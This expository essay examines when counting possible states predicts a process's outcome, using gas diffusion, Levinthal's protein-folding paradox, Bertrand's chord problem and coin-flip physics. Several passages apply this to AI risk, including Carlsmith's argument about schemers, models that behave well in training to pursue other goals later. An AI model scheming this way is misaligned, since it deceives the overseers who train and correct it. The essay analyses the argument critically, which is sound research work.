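# When counting possible outcomes predicts what a process will reach

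## What a counting argument claims and how to test it

A counting argument infers how probable it is that a process will end in a state with some property from how many possible states have that property. Physicists use this reasoning to explain why gases spread out. Creationists use it against evolution, as Gyges recounts in *Counting Arguments and AI*. They argue that working proteins are such a tiny fraction of possible proteins that chance could never have found one. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it to predict catastrophe, arguing that harmful goals far outnumber goals compatible with human survival. The forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form. If we draw from a space that holds many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely than a Y unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

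Arguments of this form have been enormously accurate in some cases, such as a gas, and wrong by enormous margins in others, such as a protein.

In *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, Goldstein counts the possible arrangements of a gas of 10<sup>20</sup> molecules in a box. If the molecules can occupy the whole box instead of only the left half, each has twice the room, so the volume of possible arrangements grows by a factor of 2 for every molecule, or 2 to the power 10<sup>20</sup> in all. The same reasoning applies to every other visibly uneven arrangement, and together these arrangements make up a fraction of the possibilities of the order of one in 10 to the power 10<sup>20</sup>. Nearly every arrangement is therefore even, and a gas released from one half of a box does spread evenly.

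A protein is a chain of amino acids that works only when folded into one particular shape. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a chain of 150 amino acids with 450 angles free to vary. Even with only coarse distinctions between angles, the chain has about 10<sup>300</sup> possible shapes, nearly all of them useless tangles. By the reasoning that worked for the gas, the chain should stay tangled. But an unfolded protein put back into suitable salt water folds in a few seconds, and Levinthal estimated that it can pass through at most about 10<sup>8</sup> shapes while folding.

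Both counts are sound. The difference lies in what happens between the start and the end of the process, which neither count describes.

### State space, measure and basin

The *state space* is the set of all configurations a system could be in. For the gas, a state is the position and velocity of every molecule; for the protein, it is a list of angles. We usually care only about which region of the space the system is in, such as "gas spread evenly". Physicists call each exact state a *microstate*, and a set of microstates that look the same at the level of interest a *macrostate*.

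Comparing the sizes of regions requires a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size to each region. We write it μ and scale it so that the whole space has size 1. When there are finitely many states and each counts equally, μ(A) is the share of states that lie in region A. A property is *typical* when it holds everywhere except on a set of very small measure. Being spread evenly is typical of the gas, and being unfolded is typical of the chain.

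The *dynamics* is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, such as the laws of motion for the molecules or the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. The *starting distribution*, written ν, gives the probability that the process begins in each state. The starting distribution and the dynamics together determine the *outcome distribution*, which gives the probability that the process ends in each region.

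The *basin of attraction* of A, written B(A), is the set of all starting points from which the process ends in A. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) defines it for systems that follow a fixed law of motion, as the set of starting points whose paths converge to A as time goes to infinity. A basin can be far larger than A itself, as a river's catchment is far larger than its mouth.

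### The gap between the count and the forecast

Someone who makes a counting argument knows μ(A). A forecast requires the probability that the process ends in A. Under a fixed rule the process ends in A exactly when it starts in A's basin, so

P(the process ends in A) = ν(B(A)).

Morr and colleagues call this quantity "basin stability" and use it to estimate how likely a disturbed system, such as an ecosystem, is to return to its usual state. If the dynamics are also random, each starting point *x* has its own probability *p*(A | *x*) of ending in A, and the forecast is the average of *p*(A | *x*) over the starting distribution.

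Going from μ(A) to ν(B(A)) replaces the measure μ with the starting distribution ν, and the region A with its basin B(A). Either replacement can change the answer completely. For example, a marble rolling in a bowl with friction comes to rest at the lowest point from every starting point, even though that point has no area and therefore zero measure.

The count and the forecast agree under some conditions. The simplest is a pure draw, such as a lottery, where someone picks a state at random according to μ and leaves it alone. The basin of A is then A itself, so the probability of A is μ(A).

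They also agree when the dynamics preserves the measure and the starting state is drawn from that same measure. The dynamics preserves the measure if, for any set A and any time *t*, the set of states that will be in A after time *t* has the same measure as A. The chance of finding the system in A is then μ(A) at every moment. The laws of motion for an isolated gas do preserve volume in the state space, but experimenters start the gas in one half of the box, a region of almost no measure, rather than at a random point of that space. Predicting what the gas will do then requires information about the dynamics as well as the count.

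*Essentially Ergodic Behaviour* (Reichert, 2020) proves that if the dynamics preserve measure, with no further assumption, almost all paths spend almost all their time in the dominant region. More precisely, if a region A fills all but a tiny fraction ε of the space, then the starting points from which the system spends less than a share 1 − √ε of its time in A have a total measure below √ε. Reichert's discussion makes two limits clear. First, the theorem also holds for dynamics under which nothing ever moves, in which case a system that starts outside A stays outside forever. Second, the shares of time refer to an infinite run, so the theorem gives no time by which a gas that starts in a corner must have spread.

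Counts and probabilities can agree in another way when a process comes to rest and only the resting places are counted. If every resting place has an equally large basin, the share of resting places with a property equals the probability of ending with it. Physicists have tested whether basins are equally large for packings, the locked arrangements that crowded particles settle into when they push one another apart. The probability of reaching a given packing from a random start is proportional to the volume of its basin. *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture* (2016) measured basin volumes for packings of 64 disks and found that they vary widely at higher densities and approach equality only as the density falls to the point where the disks just jam.

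In *Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings and their role in memory formation*, Hagh, Liu and Nagel (2026) released 67 identical spheres from random positions more than two billion times. They found over ten million packings that turned up more than once, and the basins of these packings differed in volume by a factor of up to about 10<sup>8</sup>. Packings with very small basins far outnumber the rest, but together they fill a negligible part of the space of starting positions. Someone who assumed that every packing was equally likely would therefore expect to see mostly packings that almost never occur.

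### Ten states in a row

A toy example small enough to check by hand shows the difficulty. It has ten states in a row, each with a height, and state 4 is the good one. At each step, the process moves to its lowest neighbour if that neighbour is lower than the current state. Otherwise it stays where it is.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
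| Height | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Process ends in | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only one of the ten states, state 4, is good, so counting states gives a 10% chance of a good outcome. But a process that starts at state 4 stays there, and six other starting points run downhill to it. If all ten starting points are equally likely, the process ends in the good state 70% of the time. Counting only the two resting places, states 4 and 10, would give 50%.

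Changing the starting distribution also changes the forecast, while the count stays at 10%. The process always reaches the good state if it starts anywhere from 1 to 7, but never does if it starts anywhere from 8 to 10.

The error can go in either direction. With the same one good state in ten, the forecast would have been 30% if the good state were state 10, and zero if it were state 6, which lies on a slope.

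The count is right if the process steps left or right with equal chance regardless of the heights, and stays put whenever a step would take it off either end of the row. After a long time, it is equally likely to be in any of the ten states, wherever it began, so the probability that it is in the good state is 10%.

### Five questions for a counting argument

The questions below are ordered so that an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For example, if the process only draws at random from the right measure, the count is already the forecast.

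1. Is the space the one the process acts on, and why this measure? A count depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Describe states 1 to 3 of the row as a single state, "far left", and the good share rises from one in ten to one in eight, though nothing about the process has changed. For a gas there is a physical reason to measure regions by volume, since the motion of the molecules leaves volume unchanged. Where no such reason is on offer, people tend to fall back on the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favour one of them. That describes the forecaster's ignorance. It says nothing yet about the process.

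2. Is the search blind? A search is blind when the results of earlier tries have no influence on what it tries next. Blind draws from the row would need ten tries on average to hit state 4, and blind draws from 10<sup>300</sup> protein shapes would never finish. Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search this way: local interactions form quickly and guide the rest of the folding.

3. Does the dynamics reach the largest region? A process may seek nothing in particular and still fail to wander everywhere, or take far too long about it. Goldstein holds that the motion of a gas would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep it from spreading. Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, replies that states in a small region do not move to a large one merely because it is large, so one has to examine the motion itself.

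4. How large are the basins? This question decides the matter for an *optimizing process*, one that moves its state toward higher or lower values of some quantity, as the downhill rule does in the row. Such a process squeezes many starting points into few end states, so it does not preserve the measure, and the size of a region is no guide to the size of its basin. Often the practical course is to sample: start the process many times from points drawn from ν and record where it stops. *When you can't count, sample!* (2022) builds a general method on this idea for physical systems far from equilibrium. Sampling has a floor, however. If *k* runs out of *m* end in a region, the estimate *k*/*m* carries an error of about √*k*/*m*, and two billion runs reveal next to nothing about a basin that holds less than a billionth of the starting points.

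5. What remains undecided among the states that pass selection? Optimization may rule out nearly everything and still leave several survivors that differ in the respect that matters. In the row, the downhill rule eliminates eight states and leaves states 4 and 10. A fresh count over the survivors gives 50%, and their basins give 70%, so the count needs the same scrutiny the second time. The more careful AI arguments begin at this point. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers only models that would get high reward in training, and asks how many of those would be schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. To go straight from "more of them are schemers" to "training will probably produce a schemer", he notes, one would most naturally assume that training is equally likely to select any one of the high-scoring models. He gives more weight to a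 version of the argument that does not make this direct step.

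## Choosing the space and the measure

Carlsmith singles out the step of treating every high-scoring model as equally likely. This step is an application of the principle of indifference, which anyone who turns a count into a forecast without knowing how the process selects outcomes also applies. The economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle, and *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) quotes his statement that the equal probabilities hold only relative to what we know.

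Gamblers apply the principle of indifference to dice without trouble because everyone lists the same six faces. The outcomes of most other processes can be listed in more than one way, and the principle can then give a different answer for each list.

### One question, three answers

In the 1880s the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked about a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, its corners on the circumference. Someone draws a chord, a straight line from one point of the circle to another, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Each side lies half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer exactly when it passes closer to the centre than that. Bertrand applied indifference in three ways:

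- Fix one end of the chord, turn the triangle so that a corner sits there, and let every direction be equally likely. The chord is longer when it runs inside the triangle's 60° corner, out of 180° available. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, let every point on it be equally likely, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer when the point lies on the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
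- Let the chord's midpoint be equally likely to fall anywhere in the circle. The chord is longer when the midpoint falls in a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

More than three answers are possible. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) argues that indifference here requires only that rotating the circle make no difference, and proves that every answer from 0 to 1 meets that requirement.

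In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot is 1/2. Those same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, out of a possible one, so the probability is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8.

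Side, area and volume describe the same cubes, but a distribution can be uniform over only one of them. If the side is uniform, then the face area *a* has density 1/(2√*a*), which is highest for small faces. Dividing the range into a finite number of cells and counting those does not help, because cells of equal width in side have unequal widths in area.

### Three repairs

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question has a single answer. The question doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so the answer should not depend on them. In Drory's reconstruction, Jaynes describes each chord by its midpoint. Because rotating the circle must not change the answer, the midpoint's distribution depends only on its distance *r* from the centre. Because changing the scale must not change the answer either, the probability that the midpoint lies within *r* of the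 centre must be (*r*/*R*)<sup>*q*</sup>, where *R* is the radius and *q* an unknown constant. The probability of a long chord is therefore (1/2)<sup>*q*</sup>.

To find *q*, Jaynes imagined long straws falling on a floor. One straw can cross two overlapping circles and make a chord in each, and the distribution of chords should be the same relative to either centre. That holds only for *q* = 1, which gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes also threw straws at a circle on the floor, and the results fitted the prediction.

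Drory objects that this argument already assumes the chords are made by throwing straws. If darts are thrown instead, each marking the midpoint of a chord, shifting the circle leaves the midpoint where it was and changes the chord. Invariance under the same shift then requires *q* = 2, and the answer is 1/4. Drory also gets 1/3 from the same three symmetries by letting a stick fall from a point on the circumference, and tested this method by experiment. In 700 releases the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer than the triangle's side, a share of 0.339. So the symmetries give a definite answer only once the method of drawing the chord is specified. Some defenders of indifference accept much the same condition. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, hold that the principle is safe if applied at the level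 where the randomization really occurs.

Another repair keeps indifference but restricts which variable it may apply to. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, proposes applying it to the variable that explains the others, and calls this a partial solution. An example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows why the choice of variable matters. There are 1000 ravens, each black or white, and we have seen 100, all black. If every colouring of the ravens is equally likely, the other 900 could be coloured in 2<sup>900</sup> ways, and the probability that they are all black is about one in 10<sup>271</sup>. The next raven is as likely to be white as black, however many black ones we have seen, so nobody could learn from experience.

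Huemer's rule moves the uniform measure from the colours to the underlying chance that a raven is black, because that chance explains the colours and not the other way round. If every value of the chance is equally likely at the outset, then after 100 black ravens the next is black with probability 101/102, and the next 900 are all black with probability 101/1001, or about 10%.

This is a large improvement, but it requires knowing which variable explains the other. The side explains the volume in a factory where a machine cuts edges to length, but the volume explains the side in one that pours measured amounts of metal into adjustable moulds. Knowing that a variable is basic also doesn't show that its values are equally likely. We could measure an underlying chance by its odds, or a speed by its square, and a distribution that is uniform on the original scale would not be uniform on the new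 one.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, gives up the probabilities instead. In the cube example, indifference over side length treats "at most half a foot" and "more than half a foot" the same. Indifference over face area treats four equal ranges of area the same. The lowest range contains exactly the cubes with sides of at most half a foot, and the other three together make up the rest. So "more than half a foot" has the same standing as each of its three parts. The probability of a whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, so these probabilities could be equal only if they were all zero. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution, and that every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible has the same "ignorance" value, as do its parts. A counting argument that rests on ignorance alone would then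 yield no forecast.

Other philosophers represent ignorance by a family of probability distributions instead of one. Both views avoid the contradiction, but neither helps someone who must choose between bets on the cubes. A family broad enough to express complete ignorance also rules out learning from evidence, because after any run of black ravens it still includes distributions on which the next one is almost certainly white.

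In *Problems for Probability*, Norton does not extend this pessimism to coins and dice, because their physical set-up makes the probabilities unambiguous, as when we roll a perfect cube vigorously. We can work out how a set-up can do this.

### When the choice hardly matters

In *Calcul des Probabilités*, Poincaré (1912) considered a wheel divided into many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it hard, and when it stops a fixed pointer marks one sector. The colour depends on the total angle θ through which the wheel turns, and so on the speed of the spin. We do not know how those speeds vary from spin to spin, so let the density of θ be some unknown function *f*. Poincaré's argument, now called the *method of arbitrary functions*, shows that we hardly need to know *f*.

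Draw the curve of *f* and cut the area beneath it into strips of width ε, the angle of one sector. The strips are red and black in turn, and the probability of red is the total area of the red strips. Now compare a red strip with the black one next to it. They have the same width, so their areas differ only as far as the curve rises or falls across the pair. If its slope never exceeds *M*, the height changes by at most 2*M*ε, and the two areas differ by at most 2*M*ε². If the wheel never turns further than *A*, there are *A*/(2ε) such pairs. Adding them up gives

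|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ *MA*ε,

so the probability of red is within *MA*ε/2 of one half. As the sectors get thinner, the error shrinks to nothing.

For example, suppose the wheel never makes more than 20 turns and *f* is a smooth hump over that range, (1 − cos(2π*x*/20))/20, with *x* counted in turns. Its slope never exceeds 0.016. With 36 sectors, the probability of red is within 0.005 of one half. With only two sectors, one red and one black, the probability is only guaranteed to be within 0.08 of one half.

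The philosopher Michael Strevens calls a distribution *microequiprobable* when it is nearly flat across every narrow range of this kind. This is enough because, as Schwarz explains in *Microequiprobability*, the outcome alternates between red and black so quickly as the speed rises that any reasonably smooth distribution gives each color a probability of about 1/2. The probabilities depend on the wheel's construction, so if the red sectors were twice as wide as the black ones, the same reasoning would give red a probability of 2/3. The mathematician Eberhard Hopf later extended the idea beyond the wheel and showed how steady frequencies can arise from physical processes, as Mahadevan and Yong (2011) recount in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*.

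The same effect would remove the ambiguity in the cube factory example if we asked about a cube's color instead of its size. Suppose the factory paints a cube red if its side is under a hundredth of a foot, black if it is between one and two hundredths, and keeps alternating the colors at each hundredth up to one foot.

| Probability that | Uniform over side | Uniform over area | Uniform over volume |
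|---|---|---|---|
| the side is at most half a foot | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| the cube is red | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.4925 |

The three measures give probabilities for size that differ by a factor of four, but nearly the same probabilities for colour. Size divides the cubes at a single point, so the result depends on how much probability a measure puts on each side of it. Colour alternates so finely with size that any smooth measure gives both colours nearly equal shares.

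Poincaré wrote that we could calculate nothing if we knew nothing about *f*, but that here it is enough to know that its slope is bounded. His probability therefore rests on an assumption about how people spin the wheel, and that assumption could be false. A croupier who could control the spin to within one sector would make *f* a narrow spike and could choose where the wheel stopped.

### Testing the method on coins

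A coin flipped end over end is much like a two-sector wheel that turns many times. In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed the flip of a coin that has no thickness and lands without bouncing. A coin that leaves the hand with upward speed *u* and rate of spin ω stays in the air for 2*u*/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, and so turns through an angle of 2*u*ω/*g*. It lands with the same side up as it started if that angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns. On a chart of all combinations of *u* and ω, heads and tails form alternating curved stripes, which get thinner as *u* and ω increase. As Mahadevan and Yong note, Keller's coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

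Real coins also wobble. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery modelled this in 2007, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) works through their model. Imagine an arrow sticking straight out of the face that is up at the start. While the coin is in the air, this arrow circles around a fixed direction, that of the coin's angular momentum, and keeps a constant angle ψ from it. If θ now stands for how far around its circle the arrow has travelled, the starting face is up whenever

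cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ > 0.

In a vigorous flip, tiny differences in the launch or the catch carry θ to quite different points on the circle. Poincaré's reasoning therefore applies to θ, and we may treat every value of it as equally likely. It does not apply to ψ, which the thumb sets at the launch and which stays the same until the catch. No amount of vigour spreads it out. Since cos²ψ is never negative, it shifts the balance toward the starting face. For ψ between 45° and 90°, the probability that the coin lands as it started is

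*p*(ψ) = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ).

A perfect end-over-end flip has ψ = 90° and is fair. The probability that the coin lands as it started is 0.510 at 80° and 0.608 at 60°. Below 45° the coin never turns over, though it may seem to. Diaconis and his colleagues estimated from high-speed film of 27 flips that in ordinary human flips the coin lands as it started about 51% of the time.

An effect this small takes about 250,000 flips to detect, according to the modellers' estimate reported in Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) collected 350,757 flips for *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*. Forty-eight people flipped coins of 44 kinds in runs of about 100, caught them in the hand and filmed themselves. They chose the starting side of each run at random, then started each later flip with the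 side that had just landed up. The coins landed on the side they started 178,079 times, a frequency of 0.508, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model) of 0.506 to 0.509.

Individual frequencies ranged from 0.487 to 0.601, and the overall figure drops to 0.506 without the four people above 0.53. The bias also shrank as people flipped more coins. This may be because practice reduces the wobble, but Bartoš and colleagues cannot rule out fatigue or waning attention. The flippers also knew the hypothesis. The team thinks it unlikely that the flippers steered the coins, but a study that concealed its aim from them would be a better test.

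The same flips came up heads with a frequency of 0.500 (interval 0.498 to 0.502). The wobble doesn't affect this figure. If a coin lands with the same side up as it started with probability *p*, and starts heads-up half the time, it lands heads with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is one half for any *p*. Choosing the starting side at random makes heads and tails interchangeable in the whole procedure, not just in the coin's shape.

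### Earning a uniform measure

A uniform measure is therefore appropriate only if the process justifies it. The coin toss does so because the dynamics spreads θ evenly around its circle and because the random choice of starting side makes heads and tails interchangeable. The coin's symmetry alone would not be enough, since a perfectly symmetrical coin still favours the side it started on.

Counting outcomes is also justified only over the space in which the process spreads. Mahadevan and Yong ask how thick a coin must be to land on its edge a third of the time. John von Neumann is said to have answered that the thickness should be 0.354 of the diameter, presumably by treating every orientation in three dimensions as equally likely. But a coin flipped end over end passes only through a single circle of orientations. On that circle the right thickness is 1/√3, or 0.577 of the diameter, and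 Mahadevan and Yong's experiments with thick coins confirmed this. A coin of von Neumann's proportions, flipped end over end, would land on its edge only about 22% of the time.

Anyone who proposes a uniform measure should be able to say which part of the process makes it uniform. For a gas, the usual answer is that the laws of motion preserve phase-space volume. For the goals an AI system might acquire, the answer would have to be some feature of training.

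## Levinthal's paradox and the test for blind search

If a protein folded by blind search, every shape would be equally likely. Levinthal used the number of possible shapes to show that proteins cannot fold this way.

Textbooks often use a shorter chain than Levinthal's. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, use a chain of 101 amino acids, with three possible settings for each of its 100 bonds. It has 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible shapes. Even at 10<sup>13</sup> new shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10<sup>27</sup> years. Levinthal never called this a paradox, as *Introduction to protein folding for physicists* (2007) points out, and he proposed a solution as soon as he had stated the problem.

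Levinthal's solution, in *Are there pathways for protein folding?* (1968), was a pathway, a definite series of events that takes the chain from a random coil to its folded state. Short stretches of the chain condense, and each condensed stretch makes the next one more likely. Such a series need not end in the shape with the lowest free energy, the quantity that a system at constant temperature and pressure tends to minimise. Levinthal thought that the folded state need only be *metastable*, a dip in free energy deep enough to hold the chain against ordinary disturbances. If it also had the lowest free energy, he wrote, that would be due to evolution and not to physical chemistry.

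Levinthal's evidence came from alkaline phosphatase, a bacterial enzyme made of two similar chains. After unfolding, the enzyme recovers fastest at 37°C and much more slowly at higher temperatures, but once formed it survives up to 90°C. The enzyme from some mutants recovers only below 37°C, and it also survives up to 90°C. If the chains settled into whichever arrangement was most stable at the temperature of the experiment, an arrangement that is stable at 90°C should form readily at 45°C too. The slow step was the pairing of the two chains, so the result shows that the order of events matters when the enzyme assembles, but it is only indirect evidence about how a single chain folds.

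### How small a bias is enough

Zwanzig and colleagues used a model simple enough to solve by hand to calculate how strong the guiding interactions would have to be, which Levinthal had not done.

The chain has *N* bonds. Each bond has one right setting and ν wrong ones, and a wrong setting costs extra energy *U*. A right bond turns wrong at rate *k*<sub>0</sub> and a wrong bond turns right at rate *k*<sub>1</sub>, whatever the other bonds are doing. Statistical mechanics fixes the ratio of the two rates, because extra energy *U* makes a setting less likely by a factor of e<sup>−*U*/*kT*</sup>. Here *kT* is the typical energy of random thermal jostling, about 0.6 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. With ν wrong settings, the ratio is

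*K* = *k*<sub>0</sub>/*k*<sub>1</sub> = ν e<sup>−*U*/*kT*</sup>.

We want the average time until all *N* bonds are right at once. Zwanzig and colleagues solve a set of equations for the number of wrong bonds, but a shortcut gives the same answer. Over a long run, each bond is right for a share 1/(1 + *K*) of the time. The bonds are independent, so all of them are right together for a share 1/(1 + *K*)<sup>*N*</sup> of the time. Each visit to the fully right state lasts 1/(*Nk*<sub>0</sub>) on average, because any of the *N* bonds may turn wrong and end it. Call the average time to get back *T*. The share of time in the fully right state is then the length of a visit divided by the length of a visit plus *T*, which gives

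*T* = [(1 + *K*)<sup>*N*</sup> − 1]/(*Nk*<sub>0</sub>).

Strictly, this is the time for a chain that starts with one wrong bond. A chain that starts with most of its bonds wrong takes hardly any longer unless the bias is strong, because even a nearly correct chain usually gains more wrong bonds before all its bonds are correct.

With no energy penalty, *K* equals ν and (1 + *K*)<sup>*N*</sup> is the number of possible shapes, so the formula reproduces Levinthal's estimate. The table shows the effect of increasing the penalty for a chain with *N* = 100, two wrong settings per bond, and wrong bonds that become correct at a rate of 10<sup>9</sup> per second.

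| Penalty for a wrong setting | Share of time each bond is right | Average time to the fully right state |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 2.6 × 10<sup>36</sup> seconds (8 × 10<sup>28</sup> years) |
| 1 *kT* | 58% | about 380,000 years |
| 2 *kT* | 79% | just under a second |
| 3 *kT* | 91% | about a millionth of a second |

A penalty of 2*kT*, about 1.2 kilocalories per mole, is small for a protein. Rose (2021), in *Protein folding*, puts the penalty for leaving one end of a hydrogen bond without a partner at about 5 kilocalories per mole. The rate of 10<sup>9</sup> a second is a guess, but changing it by a few powers of ten changes the required penalty only slightly.

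The search time falls because right settings last longer than wrong ones, so the chain keeps part of its progress. Moving in small steps isn't enough, since the chain changes one bond at a time in every row of the table, and in the top row it still needs about as long as a search that draws whole shapes at random. The small advantages at dozens of bonds multiply. Each bond contributes a factor of 1 + *K*, and lowering that factor from 3 to 1.27 shortens the search by more than 36 powers of ten.

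The model explains how a chain could find its folded state, but not how it stays there. At a penalty of 2*kT*, all 100 bonds are right at once only about 4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> of the time. A real protein needs further interactions to hold the folded structure together, and Zwanzig added an energy bonus for the folded state in a 1995 follow-up paper. The bonds in the 1992 model also never interfere with one another, so no arrangement of wrong bonds can block folding.

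### Funnels and pathways

Real amino acids do interfere with one another, and physicists describe the result as an *energy landscape*. Each point on the landscape is a shape of the chain, and the point's height is that shape's energy. In Levinthal's count, the landscape is a flat golf course with a single hole. Dill and Chan (1997), in *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, propose a funnel instead. The funnel's width at each height represents the number of shapes with that energy. As the chain becomes more compact and forms more favourable contacts, its energy falls and fewer shapes remain available, until only the folded one is left.

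Dill and Chan suggest a mechanism that could produce such a slope. Oily units that are close together on the chain make contact first. Each contact pulls other parts of the chain closer, which makes further contacts easier to form, much as a zip closes. This doesn't require any part of the chain to have information about the final shape, only that most locally favourable contacts belong in the final structure.

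They also argue that Levinthal's pathway was the wrong solution. A pathway leads from one starting shape to the folded one, but an unfolded protein can have almost any shape. In a funnel, every starting shape has a route to the folded one, and different molecules can take different routes. A funnel also removes the choice Levinthal's followers thought they faced between a slow search that finds the lowest-energy state and a fast one that might miss it.

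Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, agrees that a bias has replaced the random search, but shows that the bias need not be a steady fall in energy. The evidence comes from a computer model of a chain of 27 beads on a cubic grid, which has about 10<sup>16</sup> possible shapes. Of 200 chains with random interactions, at least 30 found their lowest-energy shape, in about 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> steps. At low temperature, such a chain quickly collapsed into a compact tangle with few of the right contacts. It then moved among compact shapes, without a steady fall in energy to guide it, until it reached one close to the final structure. The collapse had eliminated so many shapes that a random search through the rest was fast enough. The energy fell steadily all the way, as in an ideal funnel, only at high temperature. Karplus added that nobody yet had direct evidence of a simple funnel in any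 specific protein.

Experiments have since given each side some support. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a protein whose backbone carries deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In ordinary water, the unfolded parts exchange their deuterium for normal hydrogen, while the folded parts keep it. Researchers stop the reaction at different times, cut up the protein and weigh the pieces. The protein cytochrome c always formed the same intermediate structures in the same order. Such results led to the *foldon* model, in which groups of about 20 to 30 amino acids fold one after another, each relying on those before it.

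But this method averages over many molecules and can miss differences between them. Bhatia and Udgaonkar (2024), in *Understanding the heterogeneity intrinsic to protein folding*, report that more detailed measurements on the small protein monellin revealed four distinct groups of partly folded molecules on competing routes early in folding. When averaged, these routes look like a single orderly sequence. Still, experiments have not revealed more than a few routes for any one protein, far fewer than the funnel picture suggests. *Theory of Protein Folding* (1997) suggests that small proteins may start folding by many routes, with distinct pathways appearing only once much of the structure is in place, which would reconcile the two views. Bustamante and colleagues regard the dispute as unresolved.

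Rose questions the count. Most of the shapes in Levinthal's estimate put two atoms in the same place or leave hydrogen bonds without partners, and under folding conditions the chain hardly ever takes them. Only two kinds of local structure, helices and strands, can continue indefinitely without either problem. A typical unit of a protein has about ten segments, each a helix or a strand, which allows 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, combinations. Allowing for the different ways to connect them, Rose arrives at no more than about 10,000 basic folds. On this view, the estimate's main error was to include so many shapes that the chain hardly ever takes. The chain still has to reach the right fold out of the 10,000, and Rose holds that the sequence of amino acids determines which one it reaches.

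These models differ on how much a downhill slope guides folding, how many routes there are and how large the real space is, but none of them involves a blind search. Researchers didn't have to settle this dispute to predict a protein's final structure. The program AlphaFold predicts folded structures from databases of known proteins, though Bustamante and colleagues note that it reveals little about how the chain folds.

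### Most chains do not fold

Not every chain molecule has a funnel. In most chains the interactions conflict, because bringing two oily units together also forces an oily unit against one that attracts water. Physicists call a system *frustrated* when it cannot satisfy all its favourable interactions at once.

*Funnels, Pathways, and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* (Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues, 1995) illustrates this with two chains of 27 beads. There are two kinds of bead, and two beads that touch contribute an energy of −3 if they are alike and −1 if they differ. The best shape of either chain, the one with the lowest energy, is a cube with 28 contacts. In the chain that folds well, all 28 contacts join like beads, for a total of −84. Shapes with slightly higher energy mostly resemble the best one; an example at −78 shares 26 of its 28 contacts. The best shape of the other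 chain has four contacts between unlike beads, for a total of −76, and a completely different shape, with only 9 contacts in common, has an energy of −72. If the chain falls into that shape, it has to come almost completely apart before it can refold.

*Energy Landscape of a Model Protein* describes a more direct test of the idea. In the original computer model, conflicting interactions kept the chain from settling efficiently into its lowest-energy state. When the researchers removed the conflicts but kept the same target structure, the deep traps disappeared and the landscape resembled a funnel.

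Natural proteins are much less frustrated than random chains, and Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes named this property *minimal frustration*. They attribute it to evolution, since a protein that folds differently each time is of little use to a cell. In experiments, random and artificially designed sequences usually folded into several structures rather than one, and Bryngelson and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of sequences fold reliably. Of Karplus's 200 random chains, 30 folded successfully, which suggests the fraction is not so small, but a chain of 27 beads on a grid has far fewer ways to misfold than a real protein. Levinthal had already asked whether any random sequence of 150 amino acids would fold in a unique way, and answered "Probably not."

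Counting shapes therefore misleads us about natural proteins partly because they are an unusual sample of chains. Dill and Chan call the paradox little more than a misconception about how physical systems reach stable states, and Bryngelson and colleagues point out that the same argument would prove that crystals never form. Crystals do form, but a liquid that cools too fast can instead become a glass, stuck in one of a huge number of disordered arrangements. Random chains behave more like the glass. Physical systems often find their stable states quickly, but a particular system may not, and proteins came to do so only through selection among sequences.

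In 1992 and 1993, several groups of computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain is *NP-hard* for general sequences. This means that a fast method that worked for every sequence would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that any fast method works for every sequence, whereas Levinthal's count rules out only blind search.

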